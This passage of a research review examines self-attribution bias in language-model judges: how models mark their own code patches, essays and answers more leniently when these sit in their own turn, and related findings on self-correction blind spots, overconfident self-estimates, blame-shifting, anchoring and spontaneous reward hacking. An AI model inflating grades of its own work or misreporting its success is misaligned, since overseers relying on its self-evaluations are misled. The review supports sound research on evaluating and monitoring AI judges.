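The subtraction removes *L*, whatever its size. For example, if the direct request were worded more harshly, it would lower the marks of both responses, and the effect would cancel out. Khullar and colleagues use this argument against the idea that wording alone explains their results. But the design can't separate *L* from *R* without controls such as the earlier user turn described above. The distinction matters because *R* and *A* count as self-attribution bias, while *L* does not.

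The comparison down the left-hand column is less informative. When the caller quotes both responses, the judge scores its own 0.2 higher than the foreign one, which could be due to self-preference or slightly better writing.

The calculation also assumes that *L* and *R* are the same for both responses. This is doubtful if one response is much better than the other, since an answer that already gets 9.8 can't gain a full point. The two responses should therefore be of similar quality, with similar mistakes. The judge may also detect that it didn't write a response placed in its own turn. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that models can sometimes detect this, partly because of hidden traces of formatting.

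An estimate of *A* needs many marks because it combines the noise of four averages. If each average has a standard error of 0.1, which took 49 calls in the earlier example, the standard error is about 0.14 for a format shift and 0.2 for *A*, the difference between two shifts. An *A* of 0.6 would be three standard errors from zero, but it would describe only one pair of answers about the Berlin Wall, and a general claim about a judge needs many such pairs.

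## Does a response get a better mark when it stands in the judge's own turn?

A response often gets a better mark in the judge's own turn, mainly when the judge really wrote it. The most direct evidence is Khullar and colleagues' March 2026 study of self-attribution bias, in which models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI marked the same material in direct grading, history grading and same-reply grading. Every model showed the bias in at least one test, but some did not show it in every test. The researchers count ten models but name eleven, ranging from Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. They also describe the scale as 0 to 10 but print a rubric that starts at 1.

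The tests closest to ordinary grading used code patches, essays and answers to questions. In security reviews of code and ratings of tool use, the models also tended to judge content less risky when it appeared in their own turn.

### Marking code that tests can check

Khullar and colleagues took problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in software projects, each with tests that a correct fix must pass. They chose problems that a weaker model, Llama 70B, had failed to solve, so that plausible but wrong fixes would be common. The model under study read the description of the problem and the relevant files, then wrote one patch, a set of changes to the program meant to fix the fault. The tests then showed whether the patch worked, so no person or other model had to judge it.

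The judge then marked each patch for correctness. A 9 or 10 meant the patch should pass every test, and a 3 or 4 meant it would fail most of them.

Such a judge is useful if working patches get higher marks than broken ones. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures how reliably they do. Pick one working patch and one broken patch at random. The AUROC is the probability that the working patch has the higher mark, with a tie counting as half:

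AUROC = P(*w* > *b*) + ½ × P(*w* = *b*)

Here *w* is the mark of the working patch and *b* is the mark of the broken one. An AUROC of 1 means every working patch got a higher mark than every broken one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the marks distinguish working patches from broken ones no better than chance.

When models marked their own patches, the results were:

| Layout | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order |
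|---|---|---|
| Direct grading | 0.99 | about 1 in 100 |
| History grading | 0.92 | about 8 in 100 |
| Same-reply grading | 0.89 | about 11 in 100 |

When the patches were in the judge's own turn, its AUROC was 0.89, which would be respectable in many settings. But it had sorted the same patches almost perfectly in direct grading, so it could evidently recognise most of the faults it missed in its own turn.

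### Why it is worse to inflate only the wrong patches

Moving a patch into the judge's own turn raised the marks of broken patches more than those of working ones. This does more harm than raising every mark equally would, as an example with invented marks shows.

Suppose three working patches get 9, 8 and 7, three broken ones get 6, 4 and 3, and a developer accepts everything from 7 upwards. All six decisions are right. If every mark rises by one point, the best broken patch reaches 7 and the developer accepts it. The developer can fix this by raising the cut-off to 8, and the AUROC is still 1 because the order of the patches hasn't changed.

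Now suppose that only the broken patches rise, by two points each, to 8, 6 and 5. The one with 8 now ties with one working patch and outscores another, so no cut-off gets all six right. With a cut-off of 7, the developer accepts a broken patch, and with a cut-off of 9, the developer rejects two working ones. Of the nine pairs, seven are in the right order, one is a tie and one is wrong, so the AUROC drops to 7.5 ÷ 9, or 0.83.

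Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found both kinds of shift, both downward. They asked models for the probability that a patch was correct, then asked again with an instruction to look for bugs first. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 percentage points for working patches and 12 for broken ones, and became no better at telling them apart. Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its estimates by 8 points for working patches and 16 for broken ones, and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. With only 100 tasks, Claude's uneven shift could be due to chance (p = 0.09). For GPT-5.2-Codex, a simple statistical correction of the original estimates worked better than asking it to look for bugs.

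Part of the uneven inflation that Khullar and colleagues found may arise because working patches already score near the top of the scale and have little room to gain. A judge that was equally lenient towards everything in its own turn would then still seem to favour its failed patches. This would make the result weaker evidence that models are especially lenient towards their own mistakes, but the developer would still have a problem, because marks bunched near the top can't be used to tell good patches from bad.

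### When another model wrote the patch

Khullar and colleagues also put foreign patches into the judge's turn, which mostly didn't raise the patches' marks. The AUROC for foreign patches was 0.99 in both history grading and same-reply grading.

The researchers then extended the two-by-two design to pairs of judge and author across their set of models, comparing direct and history grading for each pair. The leniency occurred mostly when the judge and the author were the same model. Most of the format shift in code grading therefore seems to depend on the judge having written the patch, and little of it on the wording of the request or the assistant role alone. In a few of the other tests, however, some models were also lenient towards material they had not written.

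The bias can depend on the real author only if a model reacts in some way to its own writing. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) presents evidence from Llama 3.1 70B that it does.

The difference between own and foreign patches also affects how people test judges. Developers often test a judge on a fixed set of responses, because these are easy to collect and label once. If other models wrote them, the developer may measure an AUROC of 0.99 in history grading and not know that it falls to 0.92 when the judge grades its own patches. A cut-off chosen on the foreign patches will then be too low for the judge's own.

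#### A problem with the comparison

The figures for a judge's own patches and for another model's probably come from different judges. Khullar and colleagues attribute both figures to Claude Sonnet 4 in the text, but according to the caption of the chart they refer to, GPT-5 marks its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 marks GPT-5's. If the caption is right, the two judges marked the same patches, and the layout may simply have little effect on Claude Sonnet 4's marks, whoever wrote the patch.

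Judges differ a lot in how generously they grade. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), projects scored about 9 percentage points higher when the model that wrote them graded them than when other models did. But the models that gave their own projects high scores tended to give high scores to everyone's, so the 9 points are not a reliable measure of favouritism, and the gap between 0.99 and 0.89 is not a reliable measure of what real authorship adds.

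The comparison across pairs of models is better in this respect, since the same judge marks both its own patches and other models' patches, but it has average shifts instead of AUROCs. Also, according to the appendix, the judge in this experiment "is told the output was generated by a different model". If this is literally true, the other models' patches had a label that the judge's own patches lacked, and the label could have cancelled some of the leniency.

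Khullar and colleagues say they leave out same-reply results for foreign responses because of the limits on prefilling, yet they report a same-reply AUROC of 0.99 for foreign patches. It is fairly safe to conclude that judges were more lenient towards their own patches than towards foreign ones, but much less clear by how much.

### The essay test has two readings

The essay test used 600 scenarios from an ethics benchmark and 600 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models marked texts about them for harmfulness from 0 to 10, with 10 the most harmful. Khullar and colleagues kept the texts fixed and changed only the apparent author. They report this average shift for each judge:

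| Judge | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | +0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.54 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.10 |
| GPT-5 Mini | −0.15 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −0.46 |
| GPT-5 | −0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.79 |
| GPT-5 Nano | −1.27 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −2.42 |

According to the caption, a higher number means more self-attribution bias, and the list runs from the most self-flattering model to the most self-critical. On that reading, seven of the ten models were harsher on a text when it appeared to be their own, and all ten were about half a point harsher on average.

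In the text, however, Khullar and colleagues describe the same test as showing leniency, writing that models rated identical essays as less harmful when they appeared in the models' own turn and that shifts in the models' favour were more common than shifts against them. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), the earlier workshop version, has the same ten numbers and adds percentages. In history grading, 57.3% of the marks became more lenient and 14.6% became harsher, compared with 48.4% and 26.6% in same-reply grading.

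The percentages and the caption could both be right only if the harsher shifts were very large. If every model marked equally many texts and the lenient shifts in history grading averaged one point, the harsher shifts would have to average about seven points on a ten-point scale to make the overall result half a point harsher.

A mix-up over the sign is more likely. If the numbers are plain changes in the harmfulness mark, a negative number means the model rated the text less harmful, and seven of ten models were more lenient towards themselves. This would agree with the text, the percentages and the workshop version's remark that attribution moves scores "downward". It would also fit Khullar and colleagues' comment that smaller and open-weight models tended to shift more, since Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5 Nano have the largest shifts in the list. But neither version of the paper settles whether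 the caption is wrong.

The workshop version also gives inconsistent figures for the share of essays with lower harmfulness marks. Its text gives about a quarter in same-reply grading and a third in history grading, but its summary table gives 48.4% and 57.3%. The two versions also seem to differ on who wrote the essays. Khullar and colleagues class the test as one with foreign material, while the workshop version describes the texts in all its datasets except the computer-use one as model generations, mostly by the models that later rated them. The essays are therefore poor evidence either for or against leniency.

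### Answers to questions

The workshop version gives clearer numbers for open-ended questions, where models marked the correctness of their own answers. In same-reply grading, 34.1% of answers got a higher mark than in direct grading, 15.9% got a lower one and 50.0% got the same. The average rise was 0.97 points out of 10.

That average describes a typical answer poorly, because half of the marks didn't change. If the marks were whole numbers, each drop was at least one point, so the rises must have averaged more than three points to produce an overall gain of 0.97. A grader told that marks are about one point too high on average might subtract a point from every mark, which would make the unchanged half wrong and leave the largest errors mostly in place.

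Khullar and colleagues tested these answers only in the same reply, so there is no matching figure for an earlier assistant turn. They call the bias in this task modest and less consistent than in their main tests.

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers instead had the model mark every option from 0 to 10, choose one, and then mark all the options again. The chosen option's mark could rise just because the model was seeing it a second time, or because of its position in the list. So the researchers also measured how an option's mark changed when they filled it in as the answer although the model hadn't chosen it. They counted only an extra rise for the model's real choice as favouritism.

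On questions about correctness, the mark for the chosen option rose in 65.0% of cases and fell in 29.9%. The questions included 1,000 synthetic ones with no right answer, and the models became highly confident on these once they had answered. No option on these questions deserved a high mark, so making the choice must have raised the models' confidence.

The results on ethical multiple-choice questions were weaker in history grading, where 48.0% of the marks were more lenient and 40.8% were harsher. These figures and the 15.2% reported as unchanged add up to 104%, so at least one of them is wrong.

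### Stated authorship and longer reasoning

A judge can also be told outright who wrote a response. Khullar and colleagues kept insecure patches in the user turn and told the judge that it had written the patch, that a different model had, or nothing about the author. Each judge's average marks usually stayed within 0.5 points of one another across the three versions. The marks changed much more when a patch that the judge had actually written was moved into the judge's own turn.

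So the bias doesn't seem to come from telling the judge that it wrote the response. Labels can still matter, since Chae and colleagues found that all ten of their judges gave higher marks when the label named the judge than when it named another model.

In one of the code settings, Khullar and colleagues varied the limit on how many tokens Claude Sonnet 4 could use to reason before it replied. Raising the limit did not consistently reduce the bias. In some cases the bias did weaken as the reasoning grew longer, and they suggest this is because a long stretch of reasoning makes the conversation less like the one in which the model wrote the response.

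The test covered only one model and one kind of task. It gives developers no reason to rely on reasoning as a fix, but reasoning might still help a different model or work better on problems where checking an answer takes many steps.

### How general is the result?

The drop from 0.99 to 0.89 comes from a task on which the judges were almost perfect to begin with, which is unusual. Kaddour and colleagues had each model review its own patches in a fresh context, using 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection whose fixes average 107 lines across about four files. The reviewers could explore the code but could not run the tests. Their AUROCs were 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro.

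At that level, a poor layout can't make the grades much worse. The reviewers were also far too optimistic even when the patches weren't in an assistant turn. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated an average chance of success of 73%, but only 35% of the patches worked. Direct grading may remove self-attribution bias and still produce marks that are much too high.

Khullar and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts were simple. They did not test long sessions in which an agent makes many changes and a judge then reviews them all. Their history-grading prompt, as printed, also begins with the patch and omits the problem the patch should fix. A judge without that description would have less information, which could by itself lower the AUROC. The high AUROC for foreign patches in the same layout is evidence against this explanation, but it is uncertain which judge produced that result.

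Khullar and colleagues are also unclear about how they tested same-reply grading. They say in their methods that the model wrote and marked its patch in a single reply, but in their limitations that they used text from a model that had not also been asked for a mark. If the second account is right, the judge was continuing from a reply written under a different prompt, and they note that this may have made the bias look smaller than it is.

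Other experiments give mixed support. Tsui had models correct errors instead of marking them. The models fixed errors in their own output much less often than the same errors from outside, with an average shortfall of 64.5%. This is roughly what we would expect if models are lenient towards their own turns, but failing to correct an error is not the same as giving it a high mark.

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found no such reluctance. Four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote drafts under simple rules, such as using only capital letters. When a draft broke a rule, a program checked that a small edit would fix it without breaking another. Then either the model that wrote the draft decided whether to accept the edit in the original conversation, or a different model decided in a new one.

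Across 85 drafts, authors rejected 15.3% of the good edits and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of 5.1 percentage points could easily be chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from 12.9 points fewer rejections by authors to 2.7 points more). Authors showed no strong tendency to defend their drafts. But the other models rejected anywhere from 8.8% to 43.6% of edits depending on whose drafts they reviewed, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Guey and Bougault say they can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points.

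The two results are compatible. A model could be lenient when marking its own draft, where it must find the fault itself, and still respond reasonably to a proposed correction, which points the fault out.

### Newer models

Khullar and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, most of which their makers have since replaced. No published study seems to have repeated the comparison of all three layouts on the leading models of late 2026, and the closest experiments measure something slightly different.

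In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 texts (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), then planted five errors in each. The model reviewed them either in a session with the full history or in a fresh session with only the finished text. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of planted errors that the review found. The fresh session scored 28.6% and the original session 27.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.26).

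An earlier version of Song's paper reported a clear advantage for the fresh session. Song withdrew this claim after finding that 92% of the error descriptions in one same-session run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Without that run, the advantage over a single review in the original session was no longer significant. The fresh session did beat a second review in the original session, which scored 21.7%, but the reviews in these two conditions also differed in language.

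Song's result is a reason to be cautious about assuming that newer models have the same bias, but it isn't a failed replication. The reviewers listed errors but gave no marks, and a judge could find as many errors in both sessions and still mark them more leniently in one. The errors were also planted rather than made by the model itself, so the test may have missed the leniency towards real failures that Khullar and colleagues found.

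*Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, mainly a study of how well coding agents estimate their working time, covers even newer models. The agents had to rebuild programs from a compiled copy and its documentation, then guess how well they had done on a scale from 0 to 100. Hidden tests determined the true score. When the guess came in the same reply as the work, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 overrated themselves by about 20% on average. When the guess came in response to a later user turn, GPT-5.6 Sol was about 7 points too high and Claude Opus 5 was 11 to 15 points too low.

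Nobody asked these models to mark the same work in a user turn, so it is unknown how much the format changes their marks, or whether Claude Opus 5 has overcome the bias. Claude Opus 5 also had an average true score of 96.8%, which left it almost no room to overrate itself. On one task where the two later models scored only 7% and 14.5%, both guessed about 70%. A model that always guesses between 70% and 90% will underrate its best work and overrate its failures, even if it is no more lenient towards work in its own turn.

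## Why would a response's place in the conversation change its grade?

No published experiment seems to have identified what causes a lenient grade. Khullar and colleagues measured the leniency but left its mechanism to future work. Most other relevant experiments measured behavior other than grading, such as whether a model corrects a mistake or what it blames for a failure. They suggest several causes, and more than one may contribute.

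In the code tests, moving a patch into the judge's own turn raised its mark mainly when the judge had actually written it. Stating that the judge had written it made little difference. Any explanation has to fit both findings. If the assistant role alone caused the increase, patches the judge hadn't written would get higher marks too.

### An internal sign that a turn is the model's own

The tokens that mark a turn's role can influence a grade only if the model keeps track of the role while it reads or grades the response. Li and colleagues placed the same text in an assistant, user or system turn and looked for signs of this tracking inside 25 open-weight models.

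A language model processes text in a series of layers, and after each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every token. The researchers compared these lists across the three roles, using 150 short, neutral descriptions without any "I" or "you". If a model treated the assistant role as one role among others, the three versions of a text would lie about equally far apart. If it set its own turns apart, the user and system versions would lie close together and the assistant version further away. One can express this as a ratio:

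ratio = distance between the user and system versions ÷ average distance of the assistant version from the other two

In Qwen3.8-27B, the words "user" and "system" were almost as far from each other as from "assistant" before the first layer (a ratio of 0.98). After the first layer, the user and system versions of the same message text were only about a quarter as far from each other as from the assistant version (a ratio of 0.26).

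Li and colleagues call this separation a self-index and compare it to the nerve signal that suppresses a cricket's response to its own chirps. They counted a model as having a self-index if, in at least one layer beyond the first third, the assistant version was the odd one out for at least 80% of the test texts. Thirteen of the 25 models met this standard.

The researchers also asked each model who had written the message before the question: the model itself, the user or the system. Qwen3.8-27B gave the answer "you" a probability of 0.77 when the text was in an assistant turn, and at most 0.07 otherwise. Seven models attributed assistant-turn messages to themselves in this way, although they hadn't written any of the texts and were going by the layout. All seven also had a self-index. If the two properties were unrelated, this would happen by chance with probability 0.004.

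To test whether the self-index causes the recognition or only correlates with it across the 25 models, the researchers edited the self-index directly. While a model read a text in its own turn, they replaced the small part of its internal state that carried the self-index with the matching part from the same text in a user turn. In all six models they tested, the rate of "you" fell to 0.07 or less. The reverse edit made the models claim the user's messages as their own, though in some models only slightly. Random edits of the same size had much less effect.

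The self-index can also influence behaviour when nobody asks about authorship, as in most history grading. In a guessing game, a message announced that its writer had chosen a secret number. The models that could play the game acted as the chooser when the message was in their own turn, and guessed when it was in the user's turn. Whenever an edit changed a model's role, it did so in the direction the researchers had predicted.

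The study did not measure grades. In its closest test, the models had to give the last number in the text, and they were right at least 93% of the time in every role and under every edit. This doesn't rule out an effect of the self-index on judgements of correctness, because the question has one obvious answer, which a small change in the probabilities won't alter. Such a change could more easily alter a grade when the judge gives similar probabilities to 6, 7 and 8. Li and colleagues did find that models with a self-index predict the next words of a text differently when the text is in their own turn, so an effect on grades is plausible.

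Small details of the chat template also matter. The template for Qwen3.8-27B adds an empty reasoning block to the model's earlier turns. When the model answered without reasoning, leaving out this block lowered the probability of "you" from 0.79 to 0.10. Two people who run the same judge with slightly different template settings could therefore get different format shifts without knowing why.

It is also unclear whether leniency requires a self-index. Twelve of the 25 models had none, but every model that Khullar and colleagues tested was lenient in at least one task. Only two models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, appear in both studies, and both have a self-index. If models without one are just as lenient, the self-index can't be the main cause.

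### Errors that models correct only in a user's message

Tsui's experiments are closer to grading, because the model has to notice that something is wrong. Tsui put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then checked whether the model still reached the right answer. The tests used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with inserted errors, and 448 solutions containing mistakes that a language model had made itself.

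The self-correction blind spot is the proportion by which a model's success falls when the error is in its own turn:

blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the model's own turn ÷ success rate with the error in the user's turn)

If a model recovers from 80 of 100 errors in the user's message but from only 28 of the same errors in its own turn, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without extended reasoning was 64.5%. Claude 3.5 Haiku's was 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. These figures compare two recovery rates, so they don't give the share of errors that the models missed.

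The models often failed to correct errors they could correct. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after an error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. Adding "But" or "However" also reduced it, though by less.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In the collections used to train ordinary chat models, the typical example contains no words like "Wait" or "Hmm" that signal a correction, because people who write or choose model answers prefer polished ones. The typical example contains 30 such words in one large collection of reasoning by models and 170 in another. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of that reasoning cut its blind spot by 76%. Models built for extended reasoning had little or no blind spot.

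This last result makes the blind spot a doubtful explanation for lenient grades. If the two effects had the same cause, reasoning judges should be almost free of both, but Khullar and colleagues found leniency in reasoning models too, and a larger reasoning budget did not reliably reduce it.

The own-turn version of Tsui's test also differs from history grading in that nobody asks the model to check anything, and it can simply end its reply. In history grading, the user's request for a mark gives the judge a reason to look at the response again, much as "Wait" does. The blind spot is therefore more relevant to same-reply grading, where the judge goes straight from its answer to the mark. Same-reply grading did have the lowest AUROC in the code tests, though only by a small margin.

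Tsui also found evidence that the role itself can suppress criticism. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, Tsui measured the average difference between the model's internal state when an error was in its own turn and when it was in the user's. Subtracting this difference while the model processed an error in its own turn generally made it correct more errors, while a random change of the same size mostly did not. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the internal state in this direction, so the word must work in some other way. Both models are small and date from 2024, and it is not known whether the same holds for the judges people use now.

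The effect was much smaller for models' own real mistakes. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them in a user's message. The models then corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. These are mistakes the models could have caught in their own turn. The rest may have been too hard for the models to detect wherever they appeared. In the code tests, judges could detect nearly all the faults in direct grading, so the layout could make a much bigger difference.

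*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that models corrected their own claims more often when the claims were presented as someone else's than when the models were told to distrust themselves or the claims were repeated within their own reasoning. Each setting had only 30 cases, and a test of the model's final layer could not predict which errors it would correct. Song similarly suggested that reviewing in a fresh session removes whatever triggers the blind spot, but did not measure this.

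### Who or what gets the blame

People tend to blame circumstances for their own failures and character for other people's. Someone who arrives late blames the traffic, while a colleague kept waiting blames the latecomer's laziness. Psychologists call this the actor-observer asymmetry. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models share it.

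GPT-5.1 wrote 200 short records of tasks that went wrong for debatable reasons. In one, an agent (a model that carries out a task) asks a second agent to "clean up" code that is full of unused parts. The second agent deletes them, which fits the request, but the first probably also wanted everything to keep working. One can blame the second agent for not checking, or the request for being vague.

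Each model judged every record twice and had to choose between an internal cause, meaning a fault of the agent, and an external one. Only the system prompt changed. In the actor version, it told the model that it had carried out the task itself. In the observer version, the model was a reviewer looking at another agent's work. Half of the records involved a user and an agent, and half involved two agents:

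| Model | Changed verdicts, user and agent (of 100) | Changed verdicts, two agents (of 100) | Changes that excused the agent only in the actor role |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 6 | 26 | 28 of 32 |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 33 | 45 of 56 |
| GPT-5 mini | 18 | 28 | 40 of 46 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15 | 39 | 44 of 54 |
| Qwen3-4B | 33 | 32 | 58 of 65 |
| QwQ-32B | 21 | 29 | 43 of 50 |

The researchers did not run the test twice with the same role, so some of these changes may be random. Random changes should go in both directions about equally often, but 258 of the 303 changes favoured the actor and only 45 went the other way. On that reasoning, chance could account for about 90 changes, twice the 45, and the system prompt caused the other 213, or 18% of all the paired verdicts.

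GPT-5.1's low figure of 6% is not good evidence that stronger models are less biased. GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in both roles in 94 of the 100 user-and-agent records, which left little room for its verdict to change. When both parties were agents, it changed its verdict about as often as several weaker models did.

It is less clear that authorship is the cause. The observer prompt changes the model's relation to the work, but it also changes the task, because a reviewer's job is to find faults. Li, Wu and colleagues also ran a test with failures whose cause they could check, but its prompts asked for a "defensive" executor and a "critical" observer, so biased answers are unsurprising.

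The record also stayed in the same place throughout, and only a statement about the model's role changed. This makes the result closer to a label effect than to self-attribution bias. It fits poorly with the code tests, in which a statement of authorship changed the average marks very little. One possible reason is that the blame records were deliberately balanced between two explanations, so a small influence was enough to change the verdict, whereas a patch that fails its tests is much less ambiguous.

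Blame could still affect a grade. Suppose a user asks for "a short summary" and gets 300 words. A judge might give the summary a 7 if it attributes the length to the vague request, but a 5 if it attributes the length to the assistant. If a judge excuses more faults in work that appears in its own turn, it will grade that work higher wherever the rubric leaves room for excuses. A rubric based only on whether the code passes its tests leaves very little room, yet Khullar and colleagues found leniency there too, so excuses can be only part of the explanation.

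### Other influences in a conversation history

A real history may also contain the user's reactions, earlier marks and earlier drafts. These can change a grade no matter who wrote the response. Some can raise it and others can lower it.

#### The user's reactions

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi gave eight models multiple-choice questions and then showed them another model's reasoning for a different answer. In one version, a user raised this reasoning as a follow-up to the model's answer. In the other, the model saw both answers in a single message and chose between them.

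On average, the models switched to the other answer in 56.1% of cases after the follow-up and in 43.6% when they compared the two answers side by side. Seven of the eight models switched more often after the follow-up. The difference was largest for Llama 3.3 70B, at 86.0% against 56.5%. The exception was GPT-4o mini, at 37.6% against 46.1%. When the original answer was right, the models abandoned it in 45% of follow-ups and in 31% of side-by-side comparisons.

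Most of the models defended their answers less in the follow-up, where the original answer was in an assistant turn. Leniency towards what appeared to be their own turn would have made them defend their answers more, so deference to the user was the stronger influence for these models.

The style of the user's message also mattered. A user who just wrote that the answer "should be C", with no argument, persuaded the model in 84.5% of cases, compared with only 24.1% for a more formal request to assess the same bare answer.

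These percentages suggest that a judge might react to any hint of what the user thinks, though they don't apply directly to a neutral request for a mark. "Are you sure about that? Rate your answer from 1 to 10" could lower the mark, and "Perfect, thanks! Now rate your answer" could raise it. Deference could therefore hide self-attribution bias when the user is unhappy and exaggerate it when the user is happy. Kim and Khashabi tested models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may defer less.

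#### Earlier marks

A judge that grades several drafts in one conversation can see its earlier marks. People's estimates often move towards a number they saw beforehand, even when it is irrelevant. This is called anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) had eight judges mark 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In the baseline, the judge saw the task, the text and the rubric. In the anchored version, it was also told that the text was a revision and given an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers picked that score at random from those below the pass mark of 4.

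The texts were the same in both versions, but seven of the eight judges gave lower marks when the note was there. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell the most, by 0.71 points, or 14% of the scale, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change. The effect was smallest for code reviews and larger for summaries, creative writing and factual answers.

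The previous score may not have been responsible, because the anchored version also contained the attempt number, and a judge may mark down anything that seems to have failed before. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's most likely mark fell from 5 to 4 when the note was added, and changing the previous score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference. That looks more like a reaction to an earlier failure than like anchoring. On one summary, though, each extra point in the previous score raised the new mark by about a quarter of a point, which is what anchoring would produce.

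Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to ignore the earlier score and the attempt number when grading the same summary. The size of the earlier score then no longer affected the new one, but the average score still fell by 0.46 points, about as much as without the instruction. It fell further when they asked the judge to reason through each criterion. The instruction did work in a separate test, in which GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three categories. A wrong earlier label cut accuracy by about 8 percentage points without the instruction, but did not reduce it on average when the instruction was included.

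These judges saw the earlier score in the grading request itself, so the effect is not specific to history grading. But a continued conversation includes old scores by default, while a fresh request can easily leave them out. The experiment used only low earlier scores. A high one might raise the next mark, but this is untested.

#### Earlier drafts

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) found in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* that a judge gave inflated marks when it saw earlier versions of a text. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite 23 college application essays five times each. GPT-3.5 was also the judge, marking each version from 1 to 10 and giving advice for the next rewrite. The same model also marked each essay without seeing the earlier versions. People marked the essays too, and none of them saw more than one version of the same essay.

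When the judge's context included earlier versions, it gave the rewritten essays much higher marks than people did, and its marks stayed high even when people's marks fell for the last version. Its marks stayed close to people's when it graded one essay at a time. The model, essays and rubric were the same in both cases, so the extra context must have caused the inflation. The inflation was weaker with GPT-4.

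The judge may simply see its advice followed and reward the improvement instead of the essay. However, the inflation was clear only when the writer and the judge saw the same number of earlier versions. When one saw three and the other saw one, the gap between the judge's marks and people's was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues think the shared context leads the model to misread the rubric in the same way in both roles. But with only 23 essays in each arrangement, the study may also have been too small to detect a gap. Both models are long out of date, so the study is more useful as a warning than as an estimate of inflation by current judges.

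Earlier drafts raised marks in this experiment, while low earlier marks lowered later ones in the anchoring experiment. A developer who asks for a mark at the end of a long session might get one that is too high or too low, even if the judge isn't lenient towards its own work. The code tests avoided most of these effects because their histories contained no earlier drafts or marks.

### Does a judge take a foreign response for its own?

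The evidence on role and the evidence on authorship seem to conflict. In Li and colleagues' study, seven models claimed the texts in their own turns, although none of the models had written them. The models in Tsui's main test didn't correct the errors, although they hadn't written those either. But in the code tests, patches the models hadn't written mostly got the same marks in both places.

One possible explanation is that judges can sometimes tell when they didn't write a response in their history. Wang and colleagues found that some frontier models sometimes recognise turns that someone else has inserted, at rates that vary with the material. If a judge doesn't treat an inserted patch as its own, we shouldn't expect it to grade the patch leniently. This could also explain why the studies differ. A long patch contains many choices that the judge might not have made, whereas a neutral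 description of about 60 tokens, or the sentence "The answer is 3", could have come from any model.

But occasional recognition isn't enough to explain the results. A judge that recognised half of the foreign patches and was lenient towards the rest should still show about half the leniency. For nearly all of it to disappear, the judge would have to react to almost every foreign patch. It might do this without being able to report it when asked. In Li and colleagues' study, six models distinguished their own turns internally but didn't identify them as their own, so a model's answer about authorship can be a poor guide to its internal state.

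Khullar and colleagues suggest another cause, that writing a response may commit the assistant to it, much as people keep putting money into a failing project because they started it. Developers train assistants to behave coherently, and a coherent assistant usually stands by what it has just said. But a patch the judge didn't write looks like the same commitment when it is placed in the assistant turn, so this explanation also works only if the judge can somehow distinguish its own patches.

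A judge's tendency to repeat its own mistakes doesn't seem to explain the higher mark. If a judge overrated its patch because it would make the same mistake again, it should do so in direct grading too, but there the judges separated their working patches from their broken ones almost perfectly. Familiarity with its own style may help a judge identify the patch as its own, but that alone doesn't explain why the mark depends on the turn.

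Nobody has yet tested whether the self-index gets weaker when a judge doubts that it wrote a turn, or whether a weaker self-index leads to stricter marks. Nobody has measured recognition and leniency in the same judge on the same responses either, which would show whether the foreign responses that a judge fails to recognise as foreign are the ones it overrates.

Researchers could test whether the self-index causes leniency in an open-weight model such as GPT-OSS-20B. The model would grade its own patches in history grading, once normally and once with the self-index edited out. If the edit lowered the marks of broken patches to their level in direct grading, the self-index would be a cause of the leniency. If the marks stayed high, the leniency would have to come from something else the judge detects in its own work.

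## Does telling the judge who wrote the response change the mark?

In most experiments, telling the judge who wrote the response, with a few words such as "you wrote this" or the name of a model, changes the average mark by a few per cent of the scale. The mark for a single text can change much more.

### Labels on story elements

When an experimenter changes the label on a piece of prose, the judge may still recognise its own style. Chae and colleagues avoided this problem by having judges grade selections of sentences instead of prose the models had written. They started with a pool of 200 sentences, each describing an event, a style, a character or a setting. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each picked the 20 sentences they considered most useful for one story. Each model did this 30 times, and nobody wrote the stories. The same ten models then judged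 the 300 selections.

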